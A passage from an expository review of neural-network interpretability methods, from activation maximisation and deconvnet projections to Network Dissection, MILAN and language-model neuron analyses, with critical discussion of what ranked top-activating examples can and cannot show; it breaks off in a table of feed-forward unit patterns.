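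h = σ(w · x + b)

The ranking of inputs by a hidden unit's activation does not depend on the unit's output weights. Two hidden units with the same input weights w produce the same ranking of any set of inputs, even if one sends its output to the units for direction and the other to the units for convex and concave surfaces. Ranking more images, or optimising an input, would not distinguish them either. This limitation applies to every method that studies only what activates a unit.

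The output units are an even clearer example, because Sejnowski and Lehky had decided in advance that these units would represent the curvature of a surface. They tested the units with bars of light of different positions, orientations, widths and lengths, as Hubel and Wiesel had tested cells in cats. The units preferred certain orientations, responded to their preferred bar anywhere in the receptive field, and responded less when the bar was too long. Some complex cells in the visual cortex have all these properties. Someone who named the units from their preferred bar would have been wrong about what they represented.

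"Edge detector" would still have been a fair description of what activates these units most, but not of what they are for. The model doesn't show that cells in the visual cortex signal curvature. Sejnowski and Lehky offered that idea as an alternative that physiologists could test by showing real cells curved surfaces. The model's input covered only a small patch of surface, and the model assumed that the light came from above and represented the amount of curvature crudely. Some hidden units had irregular receptive fields, and Sejnowski and Lehky thought that combinations of units might carry information that nobody could find by examining them one at a time.

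Projective fields are also harder to use in deeper networks. Lehky and Sejnowski could interpret a hidden unit's outgoing weights because they had assigned meanings to the units that received its output. When a hidden unit's output goes to another hidden layer, its projective field consists of connections to units whose meanings are also unknown.

### Optimising an input instead of collecting examples

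By the late 2000s, researchers could train networks with several hidden layers, and reading the weights no longer worked well. The weights of a first-layer unit can be displayed as a picture, with one weight for each pixel. A third-layer unit has weights to second-layer units, which have weights to first-layer units, with a nonlinear function at each step. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues looked for ways to represent what such a unit does as an image.

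Erhan and colleagues first considered ranking inputs by how strongly they activated a unit. They thought the input that activates a unit most could be a good first approximation to what the unit does, and that the simplest way to find one was to take the strongest samples from the training or test set. But someone who does this has to decide how many samples to keep and work out what they have in common. Only part of each input may have caused the high activation, and it is hard to tell which part by inspection. Erhan and colleagues gave no rule for settling any of these questions. They also saw no reason to search only among images in a dataset.

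Their alternative, *activation maximisation*, searches all possible inputs of a fixed size:

x* = the x that maximises h(x), among all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation and ‖x‖ is the length of x, which measures the image's overall strength. Without the limit ρ on this length, raising the contrast could increase the activation without end. A first-layer unit behaves like a linear cell, so the input that activates it most has the same pattern as its weights, and the method gives the same picture as displaying the weights. For higher layers, the researchers started from random pixels and changed them step by step to raise the activation. After each step they rescaled the image to the average strength of images in the dataset, and they stopped when the activation no longer rose by much.

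Erhan and colleagues applied this method to two kinds of network, trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started from nine random images for each unit. To their surprise, most starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. If a unit has one dominant pattern, a single picture can represent its strong responses fairly well.

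Erhan and colleagues also checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit, by showing the network the best pattern for each unit and measuring how strongly it activated the others. The strongest responses were mostly in the unit that the pattern had been made for. But they had first adjusted the figures to remove the effect of units that respond to very many patterns, so the test would not show how common such units were. Lack of specificity can be a serious problem in later classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the output unit for "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to activate the unit for "impala" strongly as well, because the animals look alike.

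One of the two networks, a deep belief net, could also generate images. Erhan and colleagues fixed one of its hidden units at 1 and sampled images from the network with that setting. The samples looked like digits or natural patches, while the optimised images looked more like parts of them. Erhan and colleagues wrote that optimisation produces a feature and people must decide which examples fit it, whereas sampling produces examples and people must decide what they have in common. Ranking a dataset also leaves people to decide what the examples have in common. The researchers had no objective measure for choosing between the methods and preferred the optimised images because they looked more interesting.

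When the images were slightly larger, at 20 by 20 pixels, searches from different starting points no longer converged on one best pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that their methods had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple, and thought it perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit for larger images. XDream's ten different images for one unit, described earlier, fit that suspicion.

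### A face unit from video frames

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) worked at a far larger scale. They asked whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabelled images, and whether something like a "grandmother neuron" could in principle arise this way. They cited work by Gross's colleagues on cells for hands and faces, and recordings of the Jennifer Aniston cell.

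The training data was one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, reduced to 200 by 200 pixels. The network was an *autoencoder*, which learns to reproduce its input, with a penalty that keeps most units inactive for any one image. It had nine layers and about a billion weights, roughly 250,000 times as many as the shading network. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

Le and colleagues then looked for a face unit among the trained units. They assembled a test set of 37,000 images, with 13,026 faces from one collection and the rest chosen at random from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and recorded how accurately the best one separated the faces from the other images. They were looking for the unit that best fitted a name they had already chosen, which reverses the ranking procedure, where researchers start with a unit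 and look for a name.

| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit of the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without images that contained faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple templates | 74.0% |
| Best unit of the full network | 81.7% |

The templates were patches of training images, which the researchers compared directly with each test image. They are a demanding baseline because the researchers chose the best of 100,000 by its score on the test set, just as they chose the best unit. They selected from the untrained network in the same way, and it still reached only 67.0%, so this selection cannot explain most of the result.

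The faces and the other images came from different collections, so consistent differences in style could have helped a unit separate them. The fall in accuracy to 72.5% after training without faces suggests that style was not the main reason the unit could separate them. The unit also kept responding when the researchers shifted, enlarged or shrank ten face images, and when they used pictures of heads turned to different angles.

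With an accuracy of 81.7%, the face unit misclassified about 6,800 images. If all of them were faces, it missed about half the faces in the set; if none were, it responded to more than a quarter of the other images. The network's cat-face and human-body units were less accurate, at 74.8% and 76.7%, compared with 64.8% for guessing.

Le and colleagues then displayed the 48 test images that had activated the face unit most, next to an image optimised to activate it. They argued that the two methods have complementary weaknesses, since the top images may reflect noise and optimisation can get stuck at a local optimum. They took the two displays together as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of faces.

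The 48 top-activating images add little to the accuracy figure. They are about one in 770 of the test images, and more than a third of the test set was faces. The researchers had also chosen the unit because it separated faces from other images in that same set, so faces were likely to appear at the top anyway. The optimised image is more independent evidence, because the search for it did not use the test images. The most informative display was a pair of histograms of the unit's activations, which were mostly above zero for faces and mostly below zero for other images. The histograms cover the whole range of responses and show how the two groups overlap.

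The body unit shows how much a ranking depends on the dataset. Its top images were all black and white because, as Le and colleagues explain, the pictures in that test set were, though the network had learned from colour video. Someone who didn't know this might have concluded that the unit preferred pictures without colour.

### Comparing a unit with a cell

Resemblance to a cell does not establish a unit's function, because networks trained for different purposes develop similar receptive fields. The shading network developed fields like those of simple cells while learning to estimate curvature. Olshausen and Field obtained such fields in 1996 by training a model to describe natural images with few active units. Similar fields also developed in the first layer of a network that Erhan and colleagues trained to remove noise from patches of natural images. Any of these purposes, or edge detection,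 could account for a similar receptive field in a cell of the visual cortex.

A network's resemblance to recorded cells also does not show that the brain learns in the same way. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan trained a network on the area 7a problem by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from a reward instead of being corrected unit by unit. This network behaved much like the one trained with back-propagation, and like the recorded cells.

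Comparing an artificial network with the brain can show that something is possible. The parietal network showed that cells whose responses depend on both where an image falls on the retina and where the eyes are pointing can together carry an object's position relative to the head, even though no single cell does. Le and colleagues similarly wrote that a baby could, at least in principle, learn to group faces together just from seeing many of them. Their network does not show that babies do this, and they estimated that the human visual cortex has about a million times as many neurons and synapses as the network.

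Trained networks are also useful for testing the physiologists' methods, because the experimenter can check what a unit actually does. In the shading network, testing the output units with bars of light produced a convincing but incorrect account of their function. This case shows that a preferred stimulus can mislead a careful experimenter about a unit's function, but not how often this happens.

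## Ranked image patches and deconvolution in convolutional networks

Erhan and colleagues had warned that only part of an input may have caused a unit's high activation, and that it is hard to tell which part by looking. This is easier in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. A convolutional channel applies one small filter, a grid of learned weights, across the layer below, so all its activations measure the same pattern at different places. Each activation depends only on a square patch of pixels, called its receptive field. If each value in one layer covers a patch w pixels wide and neighbouring patches lie s pixels apart, a filter k values wide covers a patch w + (k − 1) · s pixels wide.

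In AlexNet, the classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each block three values wide, so a pooled value covers a region 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. The same calculation gives 67 pixels after the second pooling and 195 after the last one, in an image 227 pixels wide. In the early layers, a cropped patch shows almost exactly what a channel responded to, but after the last pooling it contains nearly three quarters of the image's area.

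### Nine patches and a backward pass

Zeiler and Fergus tried to show which parts of such a large patch matter. They trained a modified version of AlexNet on ImageNet. They noted that a single best pattern, like those Erhan optimised, doesn't show which changes to the input leave the activation high. Several real images can show this if they differ from one another. For a random selection of channels, Zeiler and Fergus took the following steps.

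1. Run the validation images, which they had held back from training, through the network and find the nine strongest activations of one channel.
2. Crop the patch that each activation depends on.
3. For each of the nine, keep that activation and set every other activation in the layer to zero.
4. *Unpool.* On the way up, the researchers record where the largest value in each pooling block was, in variables they call switches. On the way down, each value goes back to its recorded position, and the rest of the block gets zeros. If a block held 1, 5, 2 and 0, the returning value goes where the 5 was.
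5. *Rectify.* Replace negative values with zero, because activations in this network are never negative.
6. *Filter.* Apply the layer's filters in transposed form. On the way up, a filter multiplies a block of values by its weights and adds the results into one value. On the way down, it spreads one value over a block in proportion to the weights, and overlapping contributions add up.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for each lower layer until the result is a picture in pixels.

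Zeiler and Fergus call the network that carries out steps 4 to 6 a *deconvolutional network*, or deconvnet. They printed the nine resulting pictures, called projections, next to the nine cropped patches. In layer 2 the projections showed corners and combinations of edges and colours, and in layer 3 they showed textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and for birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards.

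For one channel in layer 5, the nine patches seem to have little in common, but the projections show the grass in the background and leave out the objects in front. Someone with only the patches would probably have looked for a theme among the objects and found none, or a false one. The case resembles the bird on the branch, except that here the projections gave the researchers a way to choose between the two readings.

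Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to improve the network. The original AlexNet's second-layer projections contained artefacts, which they traced to the first layer's filters moving 4 pixels at a time. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse detail, with little in between. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the step to 2 pixels and the filter width from 11 to 7, which improved classification. The pictures therefore gave some information about the network itself, at least in its lowest layers.

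To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over three test photographs. For each photograph, they recorded the total activation of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to it. Activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. They concluded that this also validated their projections for hundreds of other channels, but it is direct evidence only for the three they tested.

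They also recorded how the square changed the network's probability for the correct class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to faces, but the classification depended on a dog.

### How much of the projection comes from the photograph

The switches come from a particular photograph, so each projection contains information about that photograph as well as about the channel. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that a projection resembles a small piece of the original image. Their earlier paper, *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), showed how much the switches contribute. Many edges of the input image appeared when they projected the top layer of a max-pooling network back to pixels, but the result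 had no discernible structure when the network instead averaged the values in each block and so had no positions to record.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues made the criticism explicit in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They argued that a deconvnet projection does not directly show what the network has learned, because it depends on an input image. The method also failed to produce sharp, recognisable pictures from the higher layers of their own network, which had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. In place of the switches, they used a record of which units had been active in the forward pass. This variant, guided backpropagation, produces sharper pictures than the original method.

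The most thorough criticism is by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They showed mathematically that a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can produce these sharp pictures. Suppose a layer has many filters with random Gaussian weights, and let y be a patch of the image. Keep only the filters w that respond positively, meaning w · y > 0, and average them. The parts of the filters at right angles to y point in all directions and cancel out. The parts along y are all positive, so they do not. If each weight has standard deviation c, the average is

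c · √(2/π) · y / ‖y‖

which has exactly the pattern of the patch. Adding up the filters that responded gives back the photograph, even though each filter by itself is noise. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for a close match.

Max-pooling lets a deconvnet select the filters that responded to the input. A filter that responds negatively has an activation of zero after rectification, which is rarely the largest value in its block, so the switches mostly lead back to filters that responded positively. Without pooling, a deconvnet does not select these filters, and in a small random network it produced noise. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to that network, the deconvnet reproduced the photograph of a tabby cat that they had used as input.

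The researchers then tested VGG-16, a much deeper classifier. With random weights, both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the cat. With trained weights, the pictures contained only some parts of the image. These pictures hardly changed when the researchers started the backward pass from a different output class, and measurements on 10,000 ImageNet images confirmed this. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same, while the ordinary gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the output, changed a great deal.

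These experiments all started from output classes, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from a single activation inside a convolutional layer. The difference matters because Nie and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to class partly to the layers in between. In VGG-16, the weights into any two units of the first fully connected layer have nearly the same distribution, so the backward pass produces nearly the same mixture of signals whichever class it starts from. Their argument does not directly cover a layer-5 channel, which has its own small filter and receives signals from particular channels below. Projections from single channels may be more specific than projections from classes, but they did not test this.

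The criticism means that a crisp dog's eye in a projection is not evidence that the channel responds to eyes, since a random network can produce an equally crisp one. It doesn't affect the nine patches, which are ranked without the backward pass, or the experiments with the grey square, which measure the activation itself. For the grass channel, the useful experiment would be to cover the grass and the objects separately and compare the drops in activation. Zeiler and Fergus describe such a test only for other channels.

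### Ranking regions as a detector would

In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) called Zeiler and Fergus's method "visually attractive" and offered a simpler one to complement it, with no backward pass. Their system, R-CNN, finds objects in photographs. A separate algorithm proposes about 2,000 rectangular regions in each photograph that might contain an object of any kind. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels, runs it through a network with AlexNet's architecture and uses the output to classify the region.

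To find out what a unit responds to, they treated it as though it were an object detector:

1. Compute the unit's activation on about 10 million regions from photographs the network had not trained on.
2. Sort the regions from the highest activation to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and drop any region that overlaps too much with a higher-ranked one, a standard step called non-maximum suppression.
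4. Show the regions that remain at the top, 16 in the main paper and 24 in an appendix.

Each photograph has 2,000 overlapping regions, so without removing duplicates, slightly shifted crops of one dog could fill the display and make the unit look far more consistent than it is. Girshick and colleagues also did not average the regions, so that a reader could see if a unit responded to several different kinds of thing. On each region they outlined the unit's receptive field and printed the activation, so a reader could see how quickly the activation fell along the row, which a plain grid of images does not show.

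The units came from the last pooling layer, which has 256 channels with 36 positions each. Girshick and colleagues pointed out that a channel computes the same function at every position, so the 9,216 units compute only 256 different functions. They showed six units, chosen to be representative, and 20 in the appendix. One responded to people, one to text and one to red blobs. Another responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

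Girshick and colleagues wrote that this method lets a unit "speak for itself" by showing exactly which inputs activate it. This is true in the sense that they had no hypothesis before looking, whereas Le's group set out to find a face unit. But Girshick's group still made several choices that affect the result. They took the photographs from PASCAL VOC, a test collection for detecting 20 kinds of object, including dogs, cars and people. They chose the regions with an algorithm that looks for possible objects, and the reader sees 16 regions out of 10 million. A unit that responds to a texture covering the whole background may look like a detector of the objects that tend to appear in front of it.

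The ranking is also not enough to determine why one unit responds to both dog faces and dots. The unit may be polysemantic, responding to two unrelated things, or it may respond to a few dark spots on a lighter surface, a pattern that fits both the dots and a dog's eyes and nose. To test this, one would have to measure the unit's activation on dots in different arrangements, or on photographs of dogs with the eyes and nose removed. Girshick and colleagues did neither, and used the display to describe the mix of features in the network as a whole.

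### Measured receptive fields and labels from strangers

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, took more steps to find out which parts of an image matter to a unit and whether other people would agree on its label. They compared two networks that shared AlexNet's architecture. One had learned to classify objects from ImageNet, and the other 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores, from 2.4 million photographs in a collection called Places. Scenes consist largely of objects, but the second network had received no object labels, so if some of its units detected beds or lamps, that ability must have come from training on scenes.

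They started with the network's output, adapting Tanaka's method of simplifying objects to find what single cells respond to. They divided a correctly classified photograph into segments and repeatedly removed the segment whose removal least lowered the score for the correct class, until the network got the answer wrong. When they used segments that people had outlined and named, the reduced pictures of bedrooms still contained the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. For bookstores, a bookcase remained in 96% of cases. These results show that the network's answers depend on particular objects, but they don't show which units carry the information.

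To measure a unit's receptive field, Zhou and colleagues took the images that activated the unit most and covered part of each with a random patch 11 pixels wide, moving the patch 3 pixels at a time. This gave about 5,000 altered copies of each image, and the changes in activation gave a map of the positions that mattered. They centred the maps on the point of strongest activation and averaged them. The measured receptive field was much smaller than the one calculated from the network's architecture.

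| Layer | Width from the arithmetic (pixels) | Measured width, scene network | Measured width, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the last pooling layer of the scene network, the measured field is about 37% as wide as the theoretical one and covers about 14% of its area. The researchers could therefore crop each image to the region that had affected the activation, which largely solves the problem of oversized patches. Unlike a deconvnet projection, the map comes from measured changes in activation, so a random network would not produce false detail. But it describes the unit only near its strongest activations, since the researchers measured only those. It could also miss a feature that remains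 when any small patch is covered, such as a texture that spans a large area.

Zhou and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name what each unit responded to. Workers saw the 60 images that activated the unit most, cropped to the relevant regions. They labelled what the unit responded to in their own words, marked the images that did not fit the label, and placed it in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to objects and scenes. The researchers also planted three images for which the unit's score was strongly negative, and workers could submit the task only after marking all three as misfits.

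They defined a unit's *precision* as the share of the images that fitted its label. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, or at least 46 of the 60 images. Among these units, labels for simple elements and colours were common in the early layers of both networks, and labels for objects and scenes in the later ones. The scene network had more units labelled as objects than the object network, which had more units labelled as parts of objects.

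Sixty images leave much more room for exceptions than nine. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a unit's top nine may show only one of several types of image it responds to, and a longer list is more likely to include a second type. The precision figure also quantifies a judgement that earlier researchers had made informally. One limitation is that the worker wrote the label after looking at the same 60 images used to test it. Precision measures how uniform the top-ranked images are, so a unit that responded strongly to one lamp in a hundred and ignored the rest could still have 100% precision for "lamp".

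Zhou and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using a different set of 8,220 scenes in which people had outlined every object. They matched the workers' labels to the object names in this set, measured how well the units in the last pooling layer located those objects, and reported high scores for many units. Fifteen units detected buildings and six detected lamps, with each of the six responding to a different type of lamp. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a type of scene. The network therefore tended to develop detectors for objects that were useful for its task. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects.

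### From the top few to the top 0.5%

Labels from crowd workers are slow to collect and hard to compare between networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the scene study, replaced the workers with a calculation in *Network Dissection* (2017). They wanted to avoid having someone interpret images, and they compared their approach to how Quian Quiroga's group had studied single neurons in people. The lab's later study of scene units, which found airplane and snow detectors, used a version of this method.

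The Broden dataset combines five existing image collections in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. It also has a generated colour label for every pixel, chosen from eleven common colour names. Broden provides 1,197 concepts to compare a unit with.

The calculation differs in two ways from the one already described for the later study. The threshold lets through 0.5% of positions instead of 1%, and the labels come from Broden instead of a segmentation model. For a unit k, which here means a whole channel, the researchers find the threshold T that only 0.5% of its activations on Broden exceed. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region M where it reaches T. If L is the region labelled with concept c, the score, called the *intersection over union*, is

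IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Both sums count pixels across all images that have labels in the same category as c. As in the later study, a unit needs a score above 0.04 to count as a detector for c, and it gets the label with the highest score.

In a collection of 50,000 images with 169 positions each, the top 0.5% contains about 42,000 activations, far more than a row of nine patches shows. The score also accounts for both kinds of labeling error, since it falls when the unit is highly active outside the concept and when the concept appears without high activation.

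The fixed threshold keeps scores low, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it seems. Suppose a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the unit's marked region, about 0.5% of the pixels, lies entirely inside it. The unit marks only the concept, but its score is just 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. If the concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can reach 0.04, however selective it is. The same is true if the concept covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, because the marked region is then too large relative to the concept. These limits are approximate, because the sums skip some images, but they show that a low score may reflect the size of a concept as much as the behaviour of the unit.

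To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed online workers 15 images for each unit in the scene-trained AlexNet, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They counted a unit as interpretable if the workers agreed with the label a person had given it in the earlier scene study. A second group of workers judged these human labels again, which gives an upper limit on how well the automatic labels could be expected to do.

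| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Workers accepted the person's label | Workers accepted the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did best in the last layer, where objects and parts are common. In the first layer, Broden had too few colours and textures to describe most of the units. Bau and colleagues note that a unit that matches a concept people would recognise can still score badly if Broden lacks that concept. When the automatic and human labels disagreed, the automatic one was sometimes more specific than the evidence warranted. For one unit, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and the human one was "horizontal lines".

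A weakness of the test is that the workers judged each label against the unit's most active regions. A label that accurately described a wider range of activations but described the top 15 images badly would have failed. The ranked display therefore remained the standard for judging the result, even though the method itself had replaced it.

Using one score for every network allowed comparisons that had been impossible with pictures. Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in a layer. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on objects, and retraining AlexNet from different random weights gave similar counts. A network that had learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect from its input. They also used the count to compare single units with random directions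 in the same layer.

Network Dissection still leaves out the other 99.5% of activations. If a unit responds to dog faces above the threshold and to flowers just below it, the flowers have no effect on the score. Because the threshold is a percentile, every unit gets a marked region of about the same total size, whether its activation is near zero almost everywhere or high in half of all pictures. The scores therefore don't show how rare a unit's strong responses are.

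### Exemplar sets and generated descriptions

A fixed list of concepts can never supply a label that nobody thought to include. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, a program that writes a phrase for each unit instead of choosing from a list. It keeps the idea of a threshold and makes it the definition of a unit's exemplars. If f(x) is the unit's activation on an image patch x, and η is a threshold for that unit, the exemplar set is

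E = { x : f(x) > η }

Here x ranges over every possible patch the size of the unit's receptive field, not only those in a dataset. Unlike a top-nine list, the set includes every patch above the threshold and counts them all equally.

The definition covers everything above a threshold, a set nobody can collect. In practice, the researchers used the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the regions above the 99th percentile marked. The people and programs that wrote descriptions therefore worked from a short ranked list much like the earlier ones. According to the paper, such regions do not completely describe a unit's function.

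To train MILAN, the researchers collected descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit. MILAN learns how likely a person is to write a description d for a given exemplar set, p(d | E), and how likely people are to write d for any unit at all, p(d). It then looks for a description with a high value of

log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

The subtraction favours specific phrases. Suppose "animals" has p(d | E) = 0.02 and p(d) = 0.01, while "grass near animals" has p(d | E) = 0.01 and p(d) = 0.0001. With λ = 0.2, the value the researchers chose, "animals" scores −2.99 and "grass near animals" scores −2.76. The longer phrase scores higher, although people are half as likely to write it for this unit.

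The researchers scored how similar MILAN's phrases were in meaning to people's, on a scale that rises towards 1. MILAN scored 0.38 on a version of AlexNet it had not trained on, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection. It failed on some units with mixed exemplars. One unit responded to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. A person described another unit as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects, but MILAN described it as "noodle dishes".

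Agreement with people who looked at the same 15 images cannot show that a description predicts anything else, so the researchers tested the descriptions on a classifier. They trained it on photographs of ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half of the photographs. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with random, usually wrong, names in the corner, compared with 69.9% without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points, while removing units chosen from all 1,024 without using the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The descriptions had therefore helped identify units that affected the output in the expected way. However, the researchers used the test photographs to choose how many units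 to remove, and the gain was 3.1 points when they did not.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, object to ranking images by activation. They found that an image can activate a unit strongly even when the unit contributes little to the network's answer, as with the text on the car in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph. They instead start from an answer such as "dog", use a backward pass to divide it into contributions from each unit, and rank images by how much a given unit contributed. A single channel therefore has a different set of top images for each class the network can predict. For one VGG-16 channel, which they describe as encoding fur, they display the 12 image regions where it contributed most to the answer "dog". The backward pass relies on its own assumptions, and Nie's group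 did not test this version.

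## Ranked text excerpts and neuron viewers for language models

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each unit produces an activation for every token, just as a convolutional channel produces one for every position in a picture. To rank text, researchers usually cut it into short excerpts and score each excerpt by the unit's highest activation on any token in it. They then display the top excerpts and colour each token according to its activation.

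The colours show where in the input the activation was high, which a row of photographs doesn't, but they don't show what caused it. In most language models, an activation can depend on any earlier token but not on later ones. If a unit responds to "bank" only when "river" came ten words before, "bank" is coloured and the reader has to notice "river" without help from the colours.

### Colouring a whole text

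The first displays of this kind did not rank excerpts. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of either *War and Peace* or the source code of the Linux operating system. They used LSTMs, which read one character at a time and carry a list of stored numbers forward. At each step the network can keep, reset or add to each number. They called these numbers memory cells, but this report calls them units.

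"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" (2015) coloured each character in passages of text by a unit's value, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One unit switched on inside quotation marks. Others switched on inside comments, or inside the brackets that follow "if" in a program, and another's value rose as the code became more deeply indented. One unit tracked position in a line, starting high and falling a little with each character until the next line began.

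The line-length unit's highest activations all come at the start of lines, so a ranking would have suggested the misleading label "beginning of a line". The unit's activation falls gradually along the line, which makes it useful for predicting when the line will end, but readers can see this only if they are also shown the medium and low values.

The quotation unit also generalized to long passages. During training, the error signal could reach back only 100 characters, but the unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such units develop on short passages and then work on longer ones. They displayed only a few chosen units, however, and did not report how many others had a readable pattern or how often the quotation unit made mistakes.

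*LSTMVis* (2016) describes a tool that works in the opposite direction, from a phrase to the units. Its developers tested it on an artificial language of brackets and digits, in which every digit gives the number of brackets open at that point. They suspected that the network's units tracked this number, so they selected an opening bracket followed by a 4. The tool found several units that were active over that stretch, along with other places in the text where they were active. As with Le's face unit, the researcher starts with an idea and looks for a unit that fits it.

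### A unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a well-known unit in a similar way. They trained a recurrent network with one layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took about a month. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character, and the training included no labels for whether a review was favourable.

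The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the network and recorded every unit's value at the end of each review. They trained a classifier that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. The training included an *L1 penalty*, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero, so the classifier relies on few units. When Radford and colleagues inspected how much each unit contributed, one unit stood out.

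A histogram of this unit's final value for IMDB film reviews had two humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive, with a clear gap between them. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

Radford and colleagues took the small difference to mean that almost everything the network retains about sentiment is in this one number. The comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that the other 4,095 units add little once this one is available. Those units could contain much of the same information. Removing the sentiment unit and retraining the classifier would show whether they do.

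The accuracy figure covers every review in the test set, including lukewarm ones, so it is evidence about the unit's whole range. Radford and colleagues also tested the unit's effect on the output by fixing its value while the network generated text. Fixing it at +1 produced favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced mostly unfavourable ones, some of which contained positive sentences. This evidence covers all three claims that a label can imply, and none of it came from a list of top examples. But the method requires labelled data. A researcher with reviews labelled by sentiment will find a sentiment unit if there is one, but will not find out what else the network has learned.

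### The strongest prefixes of 160 units

Ranking doesn't require guessing in advance what a unit might respond to. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a *transformer*, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token's list of numbers separately. The feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of its weights.

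If x is the list of numbers that represents the current token and what came before it, a feed-forward unit i computes

mᵢ = max(0, x · kᵢ)

and the layer's output, leaving out a constant, is

y = Σ mᵢ · vᵢ

Geva and colleagues call the unit's list of input weights, kᵢ, its *key*, and its list of output weights, vᵢ, its *value*. The key corresponds roughly to the receptive field in Lehky and Sejnowski's shading network, and the value to the projective field.

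The model had 16 layers of 4,096 units each and was trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The researchers examined ten randomly chosen units from each layer, 160 in all.

1. Split the training text into sentences and take every *prefix*, meaning every possible beginning of a sentence. "I love dogs" has three: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".
2. Compute the unit's activation at the end of each prefix.
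3. Keep the 25 prefixes with the highest activations.
4. Ask a graduate student in language processing to find patterns that occur in at least three of the 25, describe them, and mark each as *shallow*, such as a repeated word, or *semantic*, such as a shared topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns were more common in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16.

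| Layer | Pattern the student identified | Example of a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | "Two weeks later, he came off the substitutes" |
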